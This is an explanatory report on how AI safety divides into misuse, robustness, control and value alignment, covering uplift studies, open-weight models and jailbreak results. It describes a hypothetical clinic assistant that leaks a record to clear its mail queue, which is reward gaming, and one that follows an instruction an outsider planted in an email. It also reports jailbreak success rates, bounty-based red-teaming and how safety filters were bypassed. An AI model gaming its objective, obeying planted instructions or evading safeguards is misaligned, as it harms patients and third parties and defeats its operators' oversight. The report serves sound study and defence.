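# AI safety, AI control and value alignment: how the field is divided into broader and narrower problems

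## The three definitions and the terms they rest on

AI safety is the effort to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence (AI), especially powerful AI. The field includes engineers who keep thieves from copying the software behind a chatbot, and theorists who ask whether a machine more capable than any person would pursue goals that people could accept. Their methods have little in common, and they may mean different things by "safety".

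*AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano dated 19 November 2016, is one attempt to distinguish the terms. It describes three problems, each more specific than the one before. The definitions below are based on a bibliographic summary of the post and on Christiano's 2018 account of how he had used the terms.

- AI safety: reducing the risks posed by AI, especially powerful AI.
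- AI control: getting AI systems to try to do the right thing, and above all keeping them from competently pursuing the wrong thing.
- Value alignment: building AI systems that share human preferences or values, which includes the work of making clear what those preferences are.

The word "competently" matters in the second definition because a clumsy system with a bad aim usually does little damage before someone notices, while a capable one does much more. In *Scalable AI control*, an undated post on his blog, Christiano describes the problem as a gap between how well AI systems can contribute to human values and how well they can pursue other values. The gap could open if developers become especially good at building systems that pursue a simple objective or one defined by feedback. If the things people care about fit neither form, the best systems will pursue a stand-in for them.

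Two of the three terms have since changed meaning. Christiano later used "alignment" for most of what he had called control. Other researchers now use "control" for limiting the harm an AI system can do even if its aims are bad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses the word for tools used after a system is deployed. In this report, "AI control" without a label means the 2016 problem, and the newer meaning is called "control in the later sense".

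### What "increasingly specific" means

AI control is a more specific field than AI safety, and value alignment is more specific still. Every problem of value alignment is a problem of AI control, and every problem of AI control is a problem of AI safety, but the reverse is not true in either case. Similarly, valve disease is a kind of heart disease, and heart disease is a kind of disease.

Besides control, AI safety, the widest set, includes misuse, robustness, reliability, security, privacy and other problems. The five named here are at the same level, so they can be listed in any order. The scope narrows only twice, from safety to control and from control to value alignment.

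The division into broader and narrower problems also doesn't mean that developers finish with safety before moving on to control. A developer with a product on sale may face all of these problems in the same week. Nor does the division rank them by difficulty. It leaves open whether it is harder to teach a system human preferences or to stop it from ever repeating a private letter.

The importance of control is a separate question. Christiano worked on control, but in *Scalable AI control* he guessed that doing nothing about it would probably turn out fine. He expected that by the time developers were good at building systems that do anything, they would also be good at building systems that do what people want. The case for the work was that this guess might be wrong and the problem might be serious.

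Solving value alignment would leave much of the wider problem unsolved. A system that shared its operator's values exactly could still misread a blurred form, or obey a thief who had stolen a password. Value alignment is one part of the work on control, but some approaches to control may need very little of it, because the definitions group problems rather than solutions. For example, a developer might get a system to try to do the right thing without giving it a full picture of human values, by having it carry out instructions and ask when in doubt.

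The familiar term "accident" does not match any of the three sets. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano had co-written five months earlier, defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. This excludes misuse, because somebody intends it. The definition covers both a misread form and a badly chosen objective, although only the second is a control problem.

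### Models, systems and the people around them

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Nobody writes its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes a model as passing data through layers of small connected units, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training sets these weights. Developers run the model on examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the result. During training, the model learns to detect features that no one specified. In a model for images, the first layers might learn to detect edges and the deeper ones faces.

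Training has stages, and different problems can enter at each. Developers first collect and clean the data, when they can remove private or dangerous material. Pre-training then trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, producing a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training refines the base model for a purpose. Methods include further training on a chosen set of examples and reinforcement learning, which gives positive feedback, or reward, for outputs the developers want and negative feedback for those they don't. Developers choose the data and the scoring, but training produces whatever behaviour scores well, which may differ from what they intended.

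The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Many organisations therefore build AI products around somebody else's model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. These components can include safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a system from giving harmful help, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers.

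Deployment means making the system available for its intended use, inside or outside the company. Publishing the weights for anyone to download is a separate act that the developer cannot undo.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited human oversight, using tools such as a memory, a web browser or access to a computer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agents differ from earlier generative models because they can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. For example, a person can read and discard a bad email that a chatbot drafts, but an agent may send the email before anyone reads it.

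People can have different roles in relation to such a system. The developer trains the model, builds the system, or does both. The operator is the person or organisation the system works for, whose instructions it ought to follow. A user is whoever gives it a task at a given moment, often an employee of the operator. Third parties neither run nor use the system, but its actions affect them. An adversary tries to make the system fail or to turn it against the people it serves. One person can hold two of these roles, as when a user with a grudge becomes an adversary.

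### One leaked record, seven causes

In an invented example, a developer supplies a clinic with an agent, an assistant that reads patient records, works through incoming mail and sends replies without waiting for approval. The clinic is the operator, its clerks are the users, and the patients are third parties. A stranger then receives a patient's record by email. Any of the following could explain it.

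- Misuse: a clerk who wanted the record out ordered the assistant to send it.
- Robustness: a referral form in an unfamiliar layout confused the assistant, and it took the wrong line for the address.
- Reliability: the assistant sends a small share of perfectly ordinary mail to the wrong person, and this was one of those times.
- Security: an outsider planted an instruction in an incoming email, and the assistant followed it.
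- Privacy: the record was in the model's training data, and the model repeated it in a letter to somebody else.
- AI control: the developer trained the assistant to clear the queue of unanswered mail, and sending the record cleared an item.
- Value alignment: the assistant wants to serve patients but has learned a wrong picture of what they accept, such as that they would share a record with anyone who offers to help.

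The first five are problems of AI safety but not of control. The sixth is also a control problem, because the assistant did well at something other than what was intended. Teaching it what patients care about might fix that, but so might a better way of scoring its work or a rule that it must ask before sending a record. The seventh belongs to all three sets. Changing the score for cleared mail would not help, because the problem is in what the assistant has learned about people.

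An investigator who had only the sent email could not tell the seven cases apart. If the clerk caused the leak, the log of instructions would show it. If the planted text caused it, deleting that text from the incoming email and running the case again should stop the leak. If it was a robustness failure, putting the same request on a familiar form should stop it. In the privacy case, the assistant can still reveal the record after losing access to the clinic's database, because the record is stored in the model's weights.

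The remaining three causes are harder to separate, and a pattern over many emails is more informative than any single email. An assistant that is merely unreliable should make scattered errors, such as misdirecting some records and booking some appointments on the wrong day. The queue-clearing assistant's errors should tend to shorten the queue, and they may grow worse as the assistant becomes more capable and finds more shortcuts. The assistant that misunderstands patients would keep sharing records even with no queue, but it might stop once somebody explained what patients object to. An explanation would have less effect on the queue-clearing assistant, which may already have that information but no reason to use it. Real cases will rarely be this clear, and several causes can combine.

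Different people are also responsible for the remedies. The clinic itself can withdraw a clerk's access and require a human to approve any email with a record attached. It cannot remove a record from the training data after training or change what the training rewarded, because those were the developer's decisions. Fixing the problem of the planted instruction is not clearly the job of either one, because the developer built a model that mistakes the content of a letter for an order, and the clinic connected that model to both mail from strangers and its patient files.

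### The three questions

An AI system may cause harm because a person intended it, because the system failed at what it was trying to do, or because it was trying to do the wrong thing.

For these questions, a system is "trying" to bring about a result if it keeps adjusting its behaviour towards that result as circumstances change. For example, if someone blocks the queue-clearing assistant's first shortcut, it finds another. Trying in this sense doesn't require an inner life. The system's aim can also differ from what its training rewarded, just as many people don't want children even though natural selection favoured leaving descendants.

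In the clinic, the answer to the first question is yes for the clerk and the outsider. The clerk had the right to give the assistant orders and abused it, while the outsider had no such right. The answer to the second question is yes for the unfamiliar form, the occasional slip with ordinary mail, and the repeated record, since a letter to one person should not contain another person's file. The answer to the third is yes for the queue. More than one answer can be yes for the same case. The outsider meant harm, and the assistant also failed, because it was trying to follow the clinic's instructions and mistook the outsider's instruction for one of them.

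The seventh cause is the hardest to classify with these questions, because the answer depends on how the assistant's aim is described. If the aim was to "serve the patients", the assistant failed at a good aim, but if it was to "give records to anyone who offers to help", the assistant was trying to do the wrong thing. Under the 2016 definitions, a mistaken picture of human preferences is a problem of value alignment whichever description is used. Christiano's narrower 2018 definition requires only that the system be trying to do what its operator wants, so the same assistant could count as aligned but mistaken.

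## Misuse by people who intend harm

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. A small example is a clerk who orders a clinic's AI assistant to email out a patient's record. The assistant may work perfectly, because it only has to understand the order and carry it out. Making a model more capable or more helpful can therefore make misuse worse.

### From a harmful aim to harm

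Misuse is a chain of events. A person has a harmful aim, gains access to a model, gets help from it and acts, and the act causes harm. Each countermeasure works at only one point in the chain.

Capability tests come before the person has any access. Testers set the model tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. If it does badly even when they try hard to get good results, it has little dangerous help to give. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind uses such tests: the company adds safeguards against misuse only where it finds dangerous capabilities. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks.)

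Developers can restrict access by reserving a dangerous capability for vetted users or by refusing service to whole countries. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, for instance, but Russian operators have reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide where a connection comes from.

To keep a model from helping attackers, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests and add a filter as a second barrier. Shah and colleagues would ideally remove the dangerous capability altogether, but they report that this has proved technically hard to achieve and might damage legitimate uses. Neither refusals nor filters can directly detect a person's intent. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a nurse or an attacker, and attackers can disguise what they want. Robustness research covers how often such disguises work.

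Monitoring covers many conversations over time, so it can detect an aim that isn't apparent from any single request. It may lead to an account ban, but by then the model has usually given some help, and the person can try to open another account.

The person must still act, which may take materials, money, skill and time. Countermeasures at this stage depend little on which model the attacker used, or whether they used one at all. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check its orders, and the owners of a power station can repair flaws in its software before an attacker finds them.

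A developer can test the safeguards by asking a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to get past them. Shah and colleagues recommend giving the team unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than the testers can.

### Uplift

Uplift is the difference between people's success rate with AI and their success rate without it. A model that repeats information found in any library gives little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

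Suppose 1,000 people attempt something harmful. Without a model's help, 0.1% of them succeed, so the expected number of successes is 1. With its full help, 0.5% succeed, and the expected number rises to 5. If the developer adds a safeguard that denies help to 90% of them, the expected number falls to 1.4, with 0.9 from the 900 people without help and 0.5 from the 100 who still get it.

The safeguard prevents 3.6 of the 4 extra successes, but not the one that would have happened anyway. The figure of 1.4 assumes that the people who get round the safeguard are no better at the rest of the job than the others. If they are the most skilled tenth, the true figure is higher. The number of people who try can also change. If another 1,000 people tried because help was easy to get, full help would lead to 10 successes rather than 5.

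In this example, uplift is a fivefold increase in the success rate, but only 0.4 percentage points. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each success does. An increase this small is also very hard to measure. A trial would need roughly 3,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, even if the trial could be run ethically. Researchers instead study harmless or hypothetical tasks at which more people succeed.

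### What the controlled studies found

Most of the controlled research on uplift concerns biology, where models do very well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result did not show whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work.

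Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They also had the models run without safety filters, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a poor result.

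In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely to succeed with AI) to 2.62. One reason AI didn't help more was that the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

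The models in that trial date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Effects look larger when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people without a scientific background on written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds on longer programming tasks. Its main finding was that access to AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, gives the underlying accuracy rates as 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI were still wrong most of the time. Those rates differ by a factor of only 3.4, so the 4.16 figure presumably includes a statistical adjustment.

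Helping to plan an attack falls between answering questions and doing the work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study in which non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack scenarios involving at least 100 casualties. One group used a model from the start, another worked without one, and a third used the model only to revise a plan they had already written. This let the researchers separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. Some of the model's instructions earned ratings equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Expert-quality text evidently doesn't guarantee a much better plan than people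 could produce with a search engine.

The newest and smallest trial appears in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November. Beam's developers gave ten people access to their model and ten people access to Kimi K3, a rival model, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Graders scored the plans on 14 weighted indicators. The result was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 20 people, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The trial measures what Beam's release would add to a world that already has Kimi K3, whereas the other trials measure what AI adds to a search engine or the wider internet.

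This is one reason not to rank these results on a single scale. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing estimates from written tests with estimates from laboratory work. All four studies also tested novices, so they provide almost no evidence about organised groups, insiders or states. According to the review, organised groups can pool their skills to turn information into action, and insiders can bypass the checks that stop everybody else. States may gain relatively little because they are already capable, but even a modest improvement could matter more to people with specialist staff and equipment.

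### Persuasion and influence campaigns

Persuasion requires no laboratory. A model can do the whole job in text, and researchers can measure the effect directly.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

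The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the AI systems were held to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing false claims, both of which help a propagandist who doesn't care whether the claims are true.

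In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after 5 to 10 months, the effect of AI on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

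These participants had also agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A covert campaign must first find an audience, which real campaigns have struggled to do. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the Iranian operators invented seven journalists, then used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen mostly small or midsize outlets. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

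The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who wrote much of its material and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents, and at least some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used the chatbot to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused.

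OpenAI found that the efforts to place stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. An earlier Russian campaign fits this pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banning accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* says most of the campaign's social media posts received few views, though its Telegram channels reportedly had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

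AI-generated text does little for a campaign if nobody reads it, but it may help more with getting articles past editors. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish. His comment implies that AI helped, but it isn't based on a comparison with a control group. OpenAI's evidence also covers only the campaigns it caught, and a more careful operator might be more effective.

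Linvill thought the Russians were caught partly because they used AI as a shortcut. Their reports to their superiors passed through OpenAI's servers, where the company could read them. If they had run a model on their own computers, OpenAI could not have seen the reports and would have had no accounts to ban.

### When anyone can download the model

Open-weight models, whose weights are published, make this misuse possible because their developers can't monitor conversations or restrict access, and users can leave out any filter. The weights include trained refusals, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who have the weights can often easily reverse that training.

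Some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. (Dual-use work has both peaceful and harmful applications.)

How much these missing safeguards matter depends on how capable the models are. In mid-2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. They performed about as well as closed models (those whose weights the developers keep private) from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight models*, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The two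 groups used different tests, so the difference doesn't mean the gap has started to widen again. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

An open-weight model would make the safeguard in the invented case less effective. Suppose it gives half as much extra help as the closed model, so that 0.3% of its users succeed. The 900 people whom the closed model turns away now use the open one and produce 2.7 expected successes. With the 0.5 from people who got past the safeguard, the total is 3.2, compared with 1.4 without the open-weight model. Once an open-weight model is as good as the closed one, the total returns to 5, and no safeguard on the closed model can lower it.

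A safeguard on a closed model therefore delays misuse. AISI hopes that defenders will use these months to strengthen their systems before the same capabilities become available without safeguards. But security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

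Publishing weights still has benefits. A clinic could run such a model on its own premises without sending patient records to an outside company. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, and no provider can alter or withdraw it. A developer who plans to publish weights has to do most of the safety work before release, by testing what the model can do, keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and holding back models that are too dangerous to publish.

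### Obedient assistants and malicious users

Solving alignment would not necessarily prevent misuse. In Christiano's 2018 sense, an aligned assistant tries to do what its operator wants. If the operator wants to poison someone, an aligned assistant would try to help, and a more capable assistant would be more effective at helping.

An early version of GPT-4 came close to demonstrating that a model can be very well aligned with its user and still help that user do harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recounts that OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards trained it to avoid harm. When a tester of the early version pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

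An assistant needn't put its user first. Guest and colleagues define alignment as acting the way the developer intended. A company that sells a chatbot to the public doesn't want it to help build a bioweapon, so a chatbot better aligned with the company will refuse more reliably. The clinic's assistant could likewise refuse the clerk's request because the clinic forbids sending records to strangers. A designer could also place the law or other rules of society above the developer's rules.

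I think this reply works against the clerk, but it doesn't work against the owner of the clinic.

The clinic's rules don't prevent the leak if the owner orders it. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the system is aligned with. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, so their definition excludes a developer who uses its own model to harm other people, even though the harm to the victims would be much the same.

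Open weights widen the problem, because anyone who downloads and retrains a model can replace the developer's rules with their own. Someone who steals private weights can do the same.

Giving society's rules priority raises the question of which society's rules to use. A government that uses AI to track down dissidents may be acting within its own law. Somebody has to decide whether the system should obey, and better training methods can't determine who should make that decision.

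An aligned system can still be tricked into helping an attacker. The owner of a computer network and an attacker may both ask it to look for weaknesses, in the same words. Alignment may give the system the aim of refusing the attacker, but the system also needs a way to tell which of them is asking.

Most of the remedies Guest and colleagues propose for the bad principal problem don't involve changing the model. They suggest that governments deny malicious actors access to the large computing clusters needed to train powerful systems, limit the open release of the most powerful models, and punish misuse as a crime. They also recommend making society harder to attack, for example by repairing software flaws, which would help even when the attacker's AI assistant obeys perfectly.

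## Robustness to unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Robustness means continuing to behave well on inputs that differ from the training data or that somebody has chosen to cause failure. Without it, a model that refuses a plain request for help with a weapon may grant the same request in disguise, and the clinic's assistant may misread a referral form with an unfamiliar layout.

New forms, fog and unfamiliar accents occur independently of a model's weaknesses, so a developer can hope to estimate how much trouble they will cause. An adversary searches for those weaknesses, which changes both the mathematics and the defences. An occasional error on a familiar form is a problem of reliability rather than robustness, and a system that copes well with new conditions but pursues the wrong goal in them is a control problem.

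### Distribution shift

A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls the distribution in training p₀ and the distribution in use p∗. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. The developer usually has many labelled examples (inputs with the right answer attached) from p₀, but few or none from p∗. Amodei and colleagues want a model in this position to often perform well on p∗, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

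The second requirement matters because models can fail without warning. Speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones, yet often assign high confidence to their mistakes. If a medical system did the same, a doctor might never check a wrong diagnosis.

Suppose a camera system has to detect people on a road. In its training data, 90% of the images show daytime and 10% show night. It makes mistakes on 2% of day images and 20% of night images. A test on new images in the same proportions gives an error of

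0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

The customer's camera takes half its images at night, so the error in use is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

The developer can correct the estimate by weighting each test image by p∗(x)/p₀(x), where x is the input. This ratio shows how much more common that input is in use than in training. Day images get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.556, and night images get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error is

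0.9 × 0.556 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%.

The developer can calculate this from the share of the customer's images taken at night, without any labelled images from the customer. The developer can also use the same weights in training, so that a mistake on a night image counts nine times as much as a mistake on a day image.

The method relies on an assumption called covariate shift, which means that p₀(y|x) = p∗(y|x), where y is the right answer. Some inputs may become more common and others rarer, but the right answer for each input must stay the same. The example also treats all night images as alike. If the customer's nights are foggier than those in the training data, the weights must also account for fog.

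Weighting works poorly when the two distributions are far apart. If only one training image in 1,000 showed night, each night image would need a weight of 500. A test on 10,000 images would include about ten night images, and each mistake on them would add 5 percentage points to the estimate. Two mistakes would give roughly the right answer, but there is about a 10% chance of no mistakes, which would put the estimate at 1%. With the original proportions, the test would include about 1,000 night images, and each mistake would add only 0.05 points. If the data had no night images, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

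The developer also can't test the assumption without correct labels from p∗, which it lacks. Suppose the customer's road passes a shop with life-size cardboard figures in its window. A shape that was a person in the training data is now often cardboard, but the images may look much like the old ones. The error rises, and the developer can't detect this from the unlabelled images. If the developer paid people to label a sample from the new camera, it could measure the error directly and would have less need for the weights.

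Amodei and colleagues discuss several alternatives. One is to assume that people and cardboard figures each keep the same appearance while their frequencies change, which is usually easier to check. Another is to model only the system's errors. Even if the new inputs look nothing like the old ones, this method may still show that the error is probably high, which is enough for a cautious operator. Developers can also train a model on many different conditions and hope that it works in new ones. One of the paper's writers had seen this work for speech recognition, but Amodei and colleagues recommend testing such a model on conditions substantially different from any in its training.

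Recognising a bad input is useful only if the system can then act on it. Of 1,000 images from the customer's camera, the system gets 110 wrong. If it passed every night image to a person, only 10 mistakes would remain, but the person would have to check 500 images. If its confidence scores tracked its mistakes well, it might pass on only the 150 images it was least confident about, which might contain 90 of the mistakes and leave 20. A system that is equally confident when right and when wrong can't choose images this way. Passing images to a person also doesn't work for a car at full speed, because the person couldn't respond in time.

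Agents have more ways to respond, such as moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room. But Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the field, that a minor error early in an agent's task can lead to serious actions later. They add that training an agent only on records of past behaviour avoids the danger of letting it experiment in a hospital or a factory, but the agent may behave unpredictably if conditions differ even slightly from those in the records.

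### When an adversary chooses the input

Weighting can't solve the problem when an adversary picks the inputs, because the developer would need to know p∗ in advance, and the adversary picks them after studying the model.

The camera's average error in testing was 3.8%. A burglar who knows only that it works badly in the dark will come at night, when the error rate is 20%. A burglar who discovers a coat that the camera always misses can wear it every time and raise the error rate to 100%. A second camera that makes mistakes on 3.8% of images both by day and by night has the same average, but the first burglar gains nothing by coming at night. The average doesn't show which camera is worse in the dark, or whether such a coat exists for either.

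Researchers therefore replace the average case with the worst case. They look for the model weights, θ, that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is, and δ is a change to the input x. The set Δ contains every change the adversary may make, such as altering the brightness of each pixel by up to 1%. The inner part finds the change in Δ that gives each example the highest loss, and the outer part finds the weights that minimize the average of those losses.

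Adversarial training applies this formula in a loop. For each training example, an algorithm searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered example, and the search repeats on the adjusted model. This takes a lot of computation because every training step includes its own search. The search also rarely finds the true maximum, so a model can resist every attack used in training and still fail against a better one. Any protection may also be limited to changes within Δ, so a camera trained to handle small changes in brightness may still miss the coat.

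Δ is hard even to define for language models. A slight change in brightness doesn't change what a picture shows, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a request can be completely rewritten and still ask for the same thing. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled attacks from 67 components in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the non-profit FAR.AI. Even after they restricted how the components could combine, more than 100 million variants remained. No developer can train against all of them, so developers train on a sample and add separate filters, and testers measure what still gets through.

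### How safeguards held up in 2025 and 2026

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject area, which makes it more useful to someone who needs help with many steps of a project.

Some models refuse harmful requests when asked directly but comply when attackers target their safeguards. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% under attacks on its safeguards. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

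Systems at the other end have several layers of defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to check both requests and answers. The developers wrote rules for permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the filters on those examples. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten dangerous test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let some text through after the filter had triggered a stop.

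That prototype also refused many harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) points out that a model that refused everything would get the highest score on a test of refusals alone. A later, more practical version of Anthropic's filters raised the share of attacks refused in automated tests from 14% to over 95%, while adding 0.38 percentage points to refusals on ordinary traffic and 23.7% to computing costs. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the stricter prototype, so they are not evidence about the later version.

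Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, further reduced the computation required. In their final design, a simple calculation called a probe uses numbers the main model already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. When the probe's score is high, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate model also reads the conversation, and the system combines both scores to decide. The probe and the separate model tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

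In the results below, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Extra computing, relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks of request and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
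| One check of request and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small model first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, separate model if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals is lower.

The saving in computing is better established than the gain in robustness. The figure in the last row comes from a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. At the earlier design's rate, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 weaknesses, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The results also depend on who is attacking. No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the design in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

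Attacks that bypass a model's safeguards can also make its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Attackers who lack the expertise to spot the errors would gain less than one would expect from the success rate, although a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

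Government testers have been harder to stop. By December 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but the effort required had changed. An expert took 10 minutes to break one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new technique. Other subjects were often much less well defended. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, the time needed to break the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company. Automation may shorten these times. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

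FAR.AI instead measured effort in dollars. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-designed ones on each of four models. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of weapons and hacking.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
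|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |

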